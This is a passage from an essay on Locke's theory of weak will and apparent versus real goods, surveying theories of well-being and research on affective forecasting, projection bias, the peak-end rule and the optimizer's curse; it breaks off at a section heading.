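Locke makes an exception for torture and for love or anger so violent that it leaves no room for thought, and says that God will judge people in these states mercifully. But he thinks that a man who claims he can't control his passions does control them in front of a prince, and so could do the same when alone.

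Suspension is a good remedy for haste. Aristotle distinguishes weak-willed people who act before they deliberate from those who deliberate but don't stick to the result, and stopping to think would help the hasty ones. The drunkard, however, has already examined his situation and reached the right conclusion, so he might learn nothing new by examining it for another hour.

The drunkard has more to gain from Locke's other remedy, which is to change what he enjoys (II.xxi.71). Locke says that people who first take bread or tobacco for their health can come to like it through habit, and he thinks virtue can become pleasant in the same way. The drunkard would spend sober evenings in other company until he began to look forward to them. If the value of a sober evening to him rose from 0 to 4, he would have changed V as well as V̂, and he would have less uneasiness to fight.

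### What moves someone to suspend a desire?

Both remedies face the same objection. Suspending a desire seems to be voluntary, and Locke says that uneasiness moves us to every voluntary act. At eight in the evening, the drunkard's strongest uneasiness is his desire for wine. To stop and think, he would need a still stronger uneasiness about acting too soon, in which case the desire for wine would not be his strongest. Suspension was supposed to free him from his strongest desire, but apparently he can suspend only when his strongest desire is to do so.

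The Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch pressed Locke on this in letters of 1701 and 1702, arguing that the power to suspend a desire must involve acts of will that nothing determines in advance. Vere Chappell finds some support for this in a passage that first appeared in the fifth edition, where Locke says that a man can be free "in respect of willing" when he chooses a remote good to pursue. Chappell doesn't claim that Locke accepted undetermined acts of will, only that we can't rule it out. If Locke did accept them, he gave up his general account of what moves the will, and it would be hard to explain why the drunkard suspended his desire on Monday and not on Tuesday, when nothing about him had changed.

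Locke suggests a different answer in section 53. Everyone wants to be happy, and this general desire gives people a motive to take care not to miss happiness by mistake. A man reaching for his glass may feel uneasy about whether the drink will really do him good, and this unease can be enough to make him pause. This explains how suspension can have a motive, though that motive may not always be strong enough.

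Walsh denies that suspending is something we do. She notes that Locke calls it the "source", "hinge" and "inlet" of liberty, and that he uses these words elsewhere for passive powers such as sensation. She imagines two people who drink too much the first time they try wine and are ill the next day. One works out that the wine made her ill. The next time she wants some, she remembers the pain, and the memory stops her desire as one billiard ball stops another. She can then examine whether the wine is worth the pain. The other never asked why she felt ill, so she has no such memory to stop her.

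This avoids the regress, but the evidence from Locke's vocabulary is slight, since Walsh finds only one other place where he uses "hinge". Her earlier paper described suspension as "something that we do", which is closer to Locke's statement that we are obliged to suspend our desires. If suspension only happens to people, Locke can't blame them for failing to do it. He could blame them for not paying attention to their earlier experiences, but paying attention is also voluntary, so some uneasiness would have to move them to do it. The drunkard is also a problem for Walsh's explanation, because his many painful memories don't stop him.

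The objection is less serious if the drunkard doesn't have to resist the craving when it is strongest. Suppose his discomfort about his health is 3 at both noon and eight, but his discomfort at not drinking is only 1 at noon. By Locke's rule, his worry about his health can move him at noon. He could arrange to spend the evening with a friend who doesn't drink, or ask his wife to lock up his money. Neither would require an undetermined act of will. This wouldn't help a man who never worries about his health, and Locke's theory gives him no obvious way to begin. But the drunkard does worry between his visits to the tavern. He uses that time to make resolutions, which are easy to make at noon but don't stop him from drinking at eight.

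## What makes a good real rather than apparent?

Someone who says that wine only looked good to the drinker is judging the wine by a standard. Locke's standard is the drinker's own pleasure and pain, and because different things please different people, he expects what is really good to differ from person to person.

### Locke's test

Locke says that riches or glory could no more delight everyone than cheese or lobsters could satisfy everyone's hunger, since some people find those foods nauseating. He thinks the ancient philosophers who disputed whether the highest good was riches, pleasure, virtue or contemplation might as well have argued over whether apples taste better than plums. If death were the end of us, people could choose different things and all choose rightly, just as bees enjoy flowers and beetles enjoy something else. The physician's advice about wine and sore eyes also rests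 on the idea that what is good for people depends on what they enjoy.

A standard this personal can make it hard to tell a mistake from an unusual taste. For Locke, a wrong judgement is one that the man himself "must confess to be wrong" (II.xxi.64). A scholar's low opinion of hunting therefore doesn't show that the hunter has made a mistake. The test also excludes unavoidable errors, because the man has no fault to confess, however much the apparent good differs from the real good as a result.

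Locke's "must confess" should mean that the man would confess if he knew the facts, not that he will in fact confess. People never discover some of their mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to taste it, and who could easily die without regretting this. People also confess to mistakes they haven't made, as when a man blames the wine for a sickness that came from the oysters. One of Locke's own arguments also requires the first reading. He thinks the mere possibility of heaven and hell makes a vicious life a bad choice even if there turns out to be no afterlife, and in that case the sinner will be dead before he can confess that he chose badly.

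Locke also says that fashion and bad habits have corrupted people's palates, and that we should suit our tastes to the "true intrinsic good or ill that is in things". This is odd if a thing is good only because it pleases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Smith, who enjoys breaking her promises, and explains that Locke separates happiness from true happiness, which depends on God's law. But Locke may not need a standard besides pleasure. He believes that God rewards and punishes people forever, so Smith's taste is corrupt because it will lose her far more pleasure than it brings. A reader who doesn't believe in an afterlife would have to accept that breaking promises is good for Smith if she gets away with it, just as different foods are good for Locke's bees and beetles because they enjoy different things.

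### One addict and four standards

Suppose a woman takes a drug every morning that is cheap, won't damage her health, and keeps her contented all day. She used to play the violin seriously and doesn't miss it. A day on the drug brings her 6 units of pleasure. A day of playing, with all its frustrations, would bring her 5, but she thinks it would bring only 2.

For a hedonist, the best life is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The woman underrates playing by 3, but the drug is still better by 1, so her error doesn't lead her to choose badly. If playing were really worth 7, she would be choosing badly. Other illusions don't matter to a hedonist unless they affect pleasure or pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like without their knowing they are on it. A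 person on the machine who believes she has written a great novel is wrong about the novel, but if she is enjoying herself, a hedonist would say that nothing is missing from her good.

On the simplest desire theories, what is good for someone is getting what she actually wants. The person on the machine wanted to write a novel and hasn't, so her life is going worse than she thinks. The woman on the drug wants it more than she wants to play, so getting it is good for her. She could be wrong about what is good for her only if she were wrong about whether something is what she wants or will lead to it, for example if her supplier were selling her sugar pills.

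Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, challenges this view by imagining that he injects you with a drug that gives you, every morning, a very strong desire for another dose. The doses are free and bring neither pleasure nor pain, but going without one soon becomes very painful. Suppose your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 50 and each morning's desire has a strength of 5. After eleven mornings your satisfied desires total 55, more than the 50 for the one you lost, so a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that Parfit has benefited you. He considers leaving out any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, and that desire obviously counts. He instead counts only what people want for their lives as a whole. This gives the right answer for his reluctant addict, but it doesn't count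 against the contented woman's life, because she has no wish to give up the drug.

Other people's wants reflect how little they have seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan who grew up in a monastery. He stays a monk when offered work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what the alternatives are like. On full-information accounts, what is good for him therefore depends on what he would want if he knew. By this standard, the woman is mistaken if she would choose the violin after vividly grasping both lives, and she could choose it even though playing is less pleasant. Parfit mentions that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric.

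Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. On these theories, the woman might know everything about both lives and still be wrong to prefer the drug.

| Theory | What is really good for her | What she can be wrong about | Her life on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The greatest balance of pleasure over pain | How things will feel | No mistake, since the drug brings 6 a day and playing 5 |
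| Actual-desire theory | Getting what she wants | Whether something is what she wants, or will lead to it | No mistake, if the drug is what she takes it for |
| Full-information account | What she would want if she knew what each life was like | Anything that information would correct | A mistake if, knowing both, she would want to play |
| Objective list theory | Certain goods, whether or not she wants them | Also which things are worth wanting | Probably a mistake, whatever she would want |

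The theories disagree less about Locke's drinker. Drinking makes him feel worse overall, he wants to be well the next day, he would want to stay sober if he kept the sickness vividly in mind, and most people's lists of goods include health. We therefore don't need to settle what well-being is before saying that drinking only looked good to him.

On an objective theory, any life can be lacking, even one that the person would choose when fully informed. This is an advantage in the case of John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants only to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. But it is strange to tell someone that her life is going well because it contains things she neither enjoys nor wants. Some philosophers compromise by saying that the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. The woman on the drug would then gain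 nothing from playing the violin unless she came to care about it again.

### What would a fully informed person want?

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick suggests that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of everything he could do and adequately imagined them. This definition uses only facts, including facts about what someone would want, and no value judgements. The suggestion became famous, but Parfit points out that Sidgwick goes on to reject it. Sidgwick thought people could want irrational things even with perfect foresight, and concluded that our good is what we would want if our desires were in harmony with reason. Anyone who says this has to explain which desires are in harmony with reason, and the explanation may well rely on the objective list.

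Richard Brandt, an American philosopher writing in the 1970s, proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", which has little to do with the clinical kind. Loeb (1995) gives Brandt's rough description of it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles and would prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him. If his horror would fade once he had fully taken in the facts about both places, on Brandt's account he should discount it now.

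Asking what someone would want if fully informed can give silly answers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it is showing, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, which means defining something by what would happen under a condition that would itself change that thing.

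Peter Railton avoids this problem by turning the informed person into an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons faultlessly about means. A's good depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). A+ has no use for a film listing, but he would want A to look at one. Similarly, the adviser already knows how wine will affect a drinker who has never tried it, but he would want the drinker to find out.

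David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why the adviser's wants should matter more than the man's own. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a better battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, Enoch says, improving people's desires makes sense if those desires track a good that exists independently of them, but on these theories, the desires make things good.

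Sobel replies that information is needed because people often want something other than what they will get. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how badly suited they are. She wants a happy marriage to him, which she cannot have. Sobel compares providing this information to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester makes sure that the taster is equally hungry for each flavour and has no toothpaste in her mouth, and can do this without knowing or caring which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

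This is a good answer to Enoch, but it doesn't justify giving people all the facts. A man who enjoys sausages may never want another after learning in detail how they are made. If he hadn't been told, they would taste exactly as he expected. By Sobel's reasoning, he already had an accurate idea of what eating them would be like for him, so it is unclear why the desire he would lose is any less a guide to his good.

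### Could anyone compare all those lives?

Between 1988 and 1995, Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published a critique of full-information accounts. Sobel later summed up their shared worry by saying that they didn't see how anyone could perfectly forecast all the lives open to a person. In his example, a woman comparing all the first kisses she might have had would need to know what each was like, but after one or two she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody.

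Velleman adds that the same facts can move us differently depending on how we represent them. A drinker may be unmoved by a paragraph about his liver but stop drinking when he sees a photograph of it. Leibniz would say that the photograph brings him closer to the truth, but a vivid picture of the tavern might start him drinking again. Defenders of the theory have to specify which presentation of the facts reveals his good, and more information won't settle that.

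Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubts that one adviser could appreciate all the different lives a person might lead, as the theories require. A person may need faith to appreciate a life of prayer from the inside, and may need to love risk and scorn caution to appreciate a gambler's life. A single personality can't combine all the traits needed to value such different lives. Even if it could, the woman on the drug might reasonably ask why she should take advice from someone so unlike her.

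In Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the most promising way to inform the adviser is to have her live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life of faith as one life among thousands is nothing like living it, and recovering so many memories at once might drive her mad. She might also see the ordinary person as we see someone with severe brain damage, and decide that he would be better off dead. Sobel concludes that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

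Railton can answer part of this. His adviser doesn't have to want for A what he wants for himself, just as an expert who can no longer bear cheap wine can still hope that his friend enjoys it. The worry about being better off dead is harder to answer, because the adviser's own experience distorts his view of A's life. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the distortion comes from treating A's life as a loss. People typically feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. If the adviser compared A's possible lives only with one another, he would see that some of them were well worth living.

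A at twenty and A at sixty might also have different advisers, who disagree. crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many informed versions of a person and letting them vote and trade with one another, like a parliament. Each version would need to know only some of the lives, so nobody would have to forget anything. But a vote between two people doesn't show which of them is better off, and it is hard to see why a vote between two versions of one person should. The post presents the parliament as a way of finding out what someone values, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A definition of a person's good has to be right every time, so the objections damage full-information accounts more as definitions than as advice.

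They also matter much less for small decisions. The drinker has had both sober and drunken evenings, and advising him doesn't require experience of many different lives. Bernard Williams, who applied a similar test to people's reasons for acting, required only that false beliefs be removed. That is enough to help a man who is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin.

### Is the later self a fair judge?

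The confessions Locke cites come from a person's later self, which can be biased, as in the earlier example of the drinker with a morning headache. The problem is worse when a choice changes what the person cares about.

Parfit describes an evening when he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He knows what both would be like, stays at home and never regrets it. But he would never have regretted going to the party either, so a lack of regret can't settle which was better. Parfit suggests comparing how strongly he would have approved of each. If he would have been mildly glad that he went to the party but is very glad that he read *King Lear*, he was right to stay at home.

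Krister Bykvist reaches a similar view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Suppose that a man who becomes a lawyer would rate his own life at 6 and a musician's at 3. If he became a musician, he would rate a musician's life at 8 and a lawyer's at 1. Either way, he would prefer the life he has. Bykvist thinks we should count only how a person feels about a life while leading it. We then compare 6 with 8, so the man should become a musician. This assumes that the lawyer and the musician use the same scale, which is as hard to check as it is for two different people.

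It also gives great weight to satisfaction, which some choices produce too easily. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea. He denies that this gives anyone a reason to supply him with it today, and would rather judge the addict's life by the values he has now. But present values can be too narrow. If they were all that counted, a man who can't stand opera would have no reason to learn to like it, and Locke's drunkard would have no reason to acquire a taste for sober evenings until he had one.

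Jon Elster discusses another kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. A woman who has never been allowed to study may sincerely say she doesn't want to. By the actual-desire standard, she loses nothing by not studying, and if the habit is strong enough, information alone might not change her mind.

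One way to test such a preference is to make the rejected option available, explain how the preference arose, and see whether it lasts. The fox's dislike of the grapes would vanish if someone lowered the branch. The reformed drunkard's new taste would pass the test, since he knows how he acquired it and could walk to the tavern any evening. But a contented heroin addict might pass too. Anyone who still thinks the addict has chosen badly must either give weight to his earlier preferences or hold that some things are bad for people however much they approve of them.

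L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices that change both what people know and what they want. Her main example is having a first child. She argues that nobody can know in advance what it will be like for them, and that it may change what they care about most. A man might rate a childless life at 7 and life as a parent at 4 by his present standards, but rate them at 5 and 9 if he had a child. Whichever he chooses, he will probably say that he chose well. People can also regret either choice, as Kierkegaard jokes about marrying and not marrying in *Either/Or* (1843).

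On Bykvist's view, the man should have the child, because 9 is more than 7. But he can learn about the 9 beforehand only from other parents, and how reliable their reports are is partly a question for psychologists. Paul objects that if he relied on these reports alone, he would leave his own point of view out of one of the most personal choices he will ever make. She suggests that he instead ask himself whether he wants to discover what being a parent is like and who he would become. A curious person would then have a reason to go ahead, but he still wouldn't know which life would be better for him.

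Even a choice like this can involve ordinary mistakes. If the man expects a newborn to sleep through the night, he is wrong by his present standards and by any he might have later.

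## How well do people predict what will please or hurt them?

Someone deciding whether to have a child, or whether to drink another glass of wine, has to predict how they will feel afterwards. Psychologists test such predictions by comparing them with what people later report feeling. To do this, they have to separate how much something influences a person's choices from how much the person enjoys it.

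### Decision utility and experienced utility

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later used it for the weight an outcome has in people's choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he uses, so the two have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

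Predicted utility is how good or bad someone expects an outcome to feel, and remembered utility is how good or bad he later judges it to have been. If pleasure and pain measure good, as Locke thinks, then predicted utility is V̂, and experienced utility, added up over all the consequences, is V. Decision utility can differ from both. A weak-willed drinker predicts that wine will bring him more pain than pleasure and drinks it anyway, so wine has a higher decision utility than abstaining but a lower predicted utility.

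### Tenure, break-ups and elections

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post. Thirty-three replied, as did 67 people who had been considered for tenure there in the previous ten years, 47 of whom had won it. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

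| | With tenure | Without tenure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years, predicted | 5.90 | 3.42 | 2.48 |
| First five years, reported | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.53 |
| Next five years, predicted | 5.65 | 4.97 | 0.68 |
| Next five years, reported | 5.82 | 5.23 | 0.59 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make almost five times as much difference to their happiness in the first five years as it seems to have made. Suppose one of them could be sure of tenure if she gave up her evenings and weekends for five years, which would lower her happiness by 2 points a year, or 10 in all. The work would look worthwhile to her because she would expect tenure to add 15.8 points over the ten years after the decision. The reported figures suggest it would add only 5.6, which is less than the 10 she gave up.

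These averages are unreliable because only seven respondents had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. Gilbert and colleagues also point out that the professors who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been the ones who minded it least.

To avoid this problem, the researchers followed the same people through an event outside their control. In 1994 they asked voters leaving a Texas polling station how happy they would be a month after their candidate for governor won or lost. George W. Bush beat Ann Richards. Her supporters had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to fall to 4.07, but a month later it was 5.33. They also thought better of Bush than they had expected to, although he hadn't yet taken office. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters again, so this sample was small too.

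In a larger survey, students who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27 for happiness and predicted that they would be at 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the last two months averaged 5.42. Single students were more accurate about new relationships, predicting 5.79 for six months into one, while students who had been in one for up to six months averaged 5.91. Across the three studies, people greatly exaggerated the effects of bad events but hardly exaggerated the effects of good ones.

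Later research found that people also overestimate how happy good events will make them. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students whose university assigned them to residential houses at random, so they couldn't sort themselves by how much they cared. The Harvard Crimson (2010) reports that the students overestimated both how happy they would be in the attractive houses and how miserable they would be in the others.

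### Why people exaggerate

When people predict how an event will make them feel, they tend to think about that event and forget everything else that will be happening. Psychologists call this focalism. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a mother imagining her life seven years after the death of her youngest child. She thinks about the loss but not about her other child's school play or a new project at work, which would also affect how she feels.

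The students made a similar mistake about their houses. When asked directly, they said that social life and roommates mattered most to their happiness, but just before they learned their assignments they paid more attention to the buildings. If social life is much the same in every house, comparing buildings is a sensible way to rank them, because what the houses share doesn't affect the ranking. But it is a poor way to predict how much happier one house will make someone than another, since a better dining hall is a small part of a year spent mostly with friends.

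People also underestimate how well they will recover. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news easier to bear, such as finding excuses or deciding they never wanted the thing anyway. They call the failure to foresee its effects "immune neglect". In one of their experiments, students learned that they had the worst of three personality types, according to either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's verdict is easier to dismiss, so students with a good opinion of themselves should recover from it sooner than from the clinicians' verdict. Students who only imagined getting the result expected to feel equally bad either way.

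People also get used to things that need no excuse, so excuses can't be the whole explanation. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) suggests that when people judge how happy a blind person is, they imagine going blind themselves. Becoming blind is a terrible event, but someone who has been blind for years is no longer going through it. Kahneman and colleagues give the same explanation for why most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics aren't always miserable.

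Better evidence has cast doubt on a well-known 1978 finding that lottery winners are not particularly happy. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading, but the effects on their happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. People who expect money to improve their lives may therefore be right, though they could still be wrong about how much it will improve their mood.

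### Did people misunderstand the question?

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the exaggeration in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how happy she will be in general a month after her candidate loses. Because the question mentions the loss, she takes it to mean how she will feel about losing. A month after the loss, the researcher asks only how happy she is, and she answers about her life as a whole. The two answers differ even if she predicted her feelings about the election perfectly. When Levine and colleagues asked people both times how they felt about an election or an exam grade, the predictions were accurate. Making the question clearer also reduced the exaggeration in predictions of general happiness.

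Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, had overlooked many studies that contradicted them and miscoded others. Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 1998. In the personality experiment, they measured students' feelings minutes after the bad news, when nobody could have forgotten it. They added that a voter who fails to realise that she will seldom think about the election a month later is showing focalism.

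This last reply is right about choices, though accepting it means accepting part of Levine's point. A woman deciding whether to leave her boyfriend may predict accurately how sad she will be whenever she thinks about him. But she needs to know how her life will go, including the hours when she is thinking about something else. If she uses the first prediction to answer the second question, she can choose badly even though her prediction was accurate.

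A study of home buyers largely avoids the problem of wording. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) used surveys that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but in the long run by less than they had predicted. They may also have been too optimistic about other things, such as their careers, so the house may not account for the whole error.

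The exaggeration therefore seems real, but smaller than the early studies suggested, because some of it came from the wording. Predictions can still be fairly accurate despite it. Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 and found that people who predicted stronger feelings than others also tended to have stronger feelings. People seem to be better at predicting which events will affect them most than how much those events will affect them.

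Let V be how far above or below neutral an event will make someone feel, and suppose he exaggerates everything by the same factor k, so that he predicts V̂ = kV. If k is 3, events worth 2 and 1 look like 6 and 3, and he still prefers the better one. He can choose badly when he exaggerates one side of a choice more than the other, as the professor might if she triples the value of tenure but correctly predicts how much she will mind losing her weekends.

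### Choosing while hungry

People also judge what they will want later by how they feel now. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack a week in advance, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The researchers told each employee whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table shows how many in each group of 50 chose an unhealthy snack.

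| | Hungry when the snack arrives | Full when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 39 | 22 |
| Full when choosing | 27 | 13 |

The employees allowed for how hungry they would be a week later. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choices, even though it had nothing to do with how much they would enjoy the snack then.

In 2003 the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this mistake projection bias and gave a simple formula for it. Let u(then) be what something will be worth to a person in his future state, and u(now) what it would be worth to him in his present one. He predicts

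(1 − α) × u(then) + α × u(now),

where α is 0 if he predicts perfectly and 1 if he assumes that he will always feel as he does now. For example, a chocolate bar is worth 8 to a hungry man and 2 to a full one, while an apple is worth 4 either way. If α is one-half, a hungry man choosing for a time when he will be full predicts that the chocolate will be worth 5. He picks it over the apple and ends up 2 worse off. A full man choosing for a time when he will be hungry also predicts 5. He is just as far from the truth, but he makes the right choice.

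The snack experiment is better evidence of projection in hungry people than in full ones. A full man who chooses fruit for a hungry afternoon may know he will want chocolate and be trying to keep himself from eating it. It is harder to see why a hungry man would deliberately choose chocolate for a time when he will be full.

When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About 70% of those who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. They don't attribute this to bad prediction, because it happened even among people who were equally hungry both times. It looks more like the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounters.

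### Where Locke's account fits

Some evidence fits Locke's view that people underrate later pains. Read and van Leeuwen mention an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that heroin addicts who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug later. Locke's drunkard is in a similar position at noon, when he isn't thirsty and staying away from the tavern that night seems easy.

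Wilson and Gilbert say that people overestimate their future feelings more often than they underestimate them. The Happier Lives Institute finds one exception, future anhedonia, which is the tendency to expect the same event to feel weaker if it happens later. Kassam's subjects showed this tendency when they predicted how getting $20 would feel.

Locke says little about people who, like Leibniz's misers and ambitious men, overrate what is remote. People can also overrate a remote evil. Suppose a student's happiness is 4.5 in her relationship, and she expects a break-up to lower it to 3.89. She will stay. But if her happiness would in fact recover to 5.42, like that of the students who had been through a break-up, she would do better to leave.

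People seem to underrate cravings and pains when they aren't feeling them, and to overrate the lasting effects of changes in their circumstances, such as a new house or a lost job. Locke writes mostly about drink, hunger and idleness, so he was likely to notice the underestimates.

Exaggeration can also offset another mistake. Suppose that for Locke's drinker, the pleasure of drinking is 10 and tomorrow's sickness is 16. If he gives the sickness half its weight, it counts for 8, and he drinks. If he also exaggerates it to 24, it counts for 12, and he stays sober. If he then corrected only the exaggeration, he would drink.

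### Remembering pain

People who predict badly can learn only from what they remember of their experiences. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which memory led people to choose more pain over less.

In one experiment, first published in 1993, 32 people held a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When offered a choice of trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the long one. Among the 21 people whose pain had clearly fallen towards the end, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people, 65 percent chose the long trial.

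Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its end, and almost ignore how long it lasted. The 21 people whose pain fell rated it, on average, 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, on a scale from 0 to 14. If we assume for simplicity that the pain stayed at 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell steadily, the two trials compare as follows.

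| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (rating × seconds) | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 510 + 6.45 × 30 = 703.5 |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial contains 38 percent more pain but leaves a milder memory.

Adding up the pain in this way assumes that each moment counts separately and that the order doesn't matter. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with both assumptions. Many people would rather have a holiday that starts badly and ends well than one with the same hours in reverse, so someone might defend choosing the long trial because it ends better. But when Kahneman's subjects compared descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side, they almost always preferred the short one. Most people in the cold-water experiment could also say which trial had lasted longer, but they seem not to have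 used that knowledge when they chose.

Memories of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, follow the same pattern. Patients in Toronto rated their discomfort every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The average of peak and end discomfort correlated at 0.67 with their later judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. The length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, correlated at only 0.03. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tube in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, milder than what came before, and the group that had it remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

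The extra minute could still be good for patients. Kahneman and colleagues wanted to know whether a less unpleasant memory would make patients more willing to come back for another examination, which might save their lives. Memories are also among an event's consequences, because they please or upset people each time they are recalled. But the patients still had an extra minute of discomfort, even if they remember less discomfort overall.

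A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak and end of an experience together predict later judgements of it well, though no better than the average of all its moments, and that duration has almost no effect. The evidence that people neglect duration therefore seems stronger than the evidence that peaks and endings play a special role.

Duration neglect may also help explain why a drinker doesn't learn from his hangovers. Suppose his pleasure rates +5 an hour for two hours, and his sickness rates −2 an hour for eight hours. The totals are 10 and −16, but the average of the peak, +5, and the end, −2, is +1.5, so by the following week he may remember it as a good night. This example applies the peak-end rule beyond the evidence, because none of the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe mixed pleasure with pain. But they suspect that duration neglect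 is part of why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

Locke judges whether a man chose wrongly by what the man must later admit, and that admission will usually rest on memory. Memory is good evidence about many things, such as whether wine made him ill at all, but it can be wrong about how bad the illness was, just as a prediction can. Likewise, a parent who tells a childless friend about the early years of raising a child may be right about what happened but wrong about how good or bad it felt.

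Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the answers. The drinker might say that he enjoyed himself for two hours and felt rather ill for eight. He would then have the right numbers, even if he still thought he'd had a good night.

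## Why does picking the best-looking option invite error?

Someone who picks the best-looking option tends to be disappointed by it, because an option is more likely to look best if he has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer’s curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose a man is choosing between two restaurants, each worth 0 to him. He is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by 1. In three of the four possible combinations, at least one restaurant looks worth +1, and he goes there. In the fourth, both look worth −1. The restaurant he picks therefore looks worth (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 on average, though it is worth 0. The one he turns down looks worth −0.5 on average, but he doesn't eat there, so he doesn't find out when he has underestimated it.

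The effect grows with the number of options. In the next table, every option is worth 0 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two-thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1.

| Number of options | How good the best-looking one looks, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Let b be the option that is really best and c the one that looks best. Suppose each estimate is right on average, whatever the true values are. The options can differ in value, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

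1. V̂(c) is at least V̂(b), because c looks best.
2. On average, V̂(b) equals V(b), because the estimates are unbiased.
3. V(b) is at least V(c), because b is best.
4. So on average, V̂(c) is at least V(c).

On average, the chosen option looks at least as good as the best option really is, and therefore at least as good as the chosen option itself really is. If any option other than the truly best one has a chance of looking best, the chosen option will on average look better than it is.

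### Disappointment without a wrong choice

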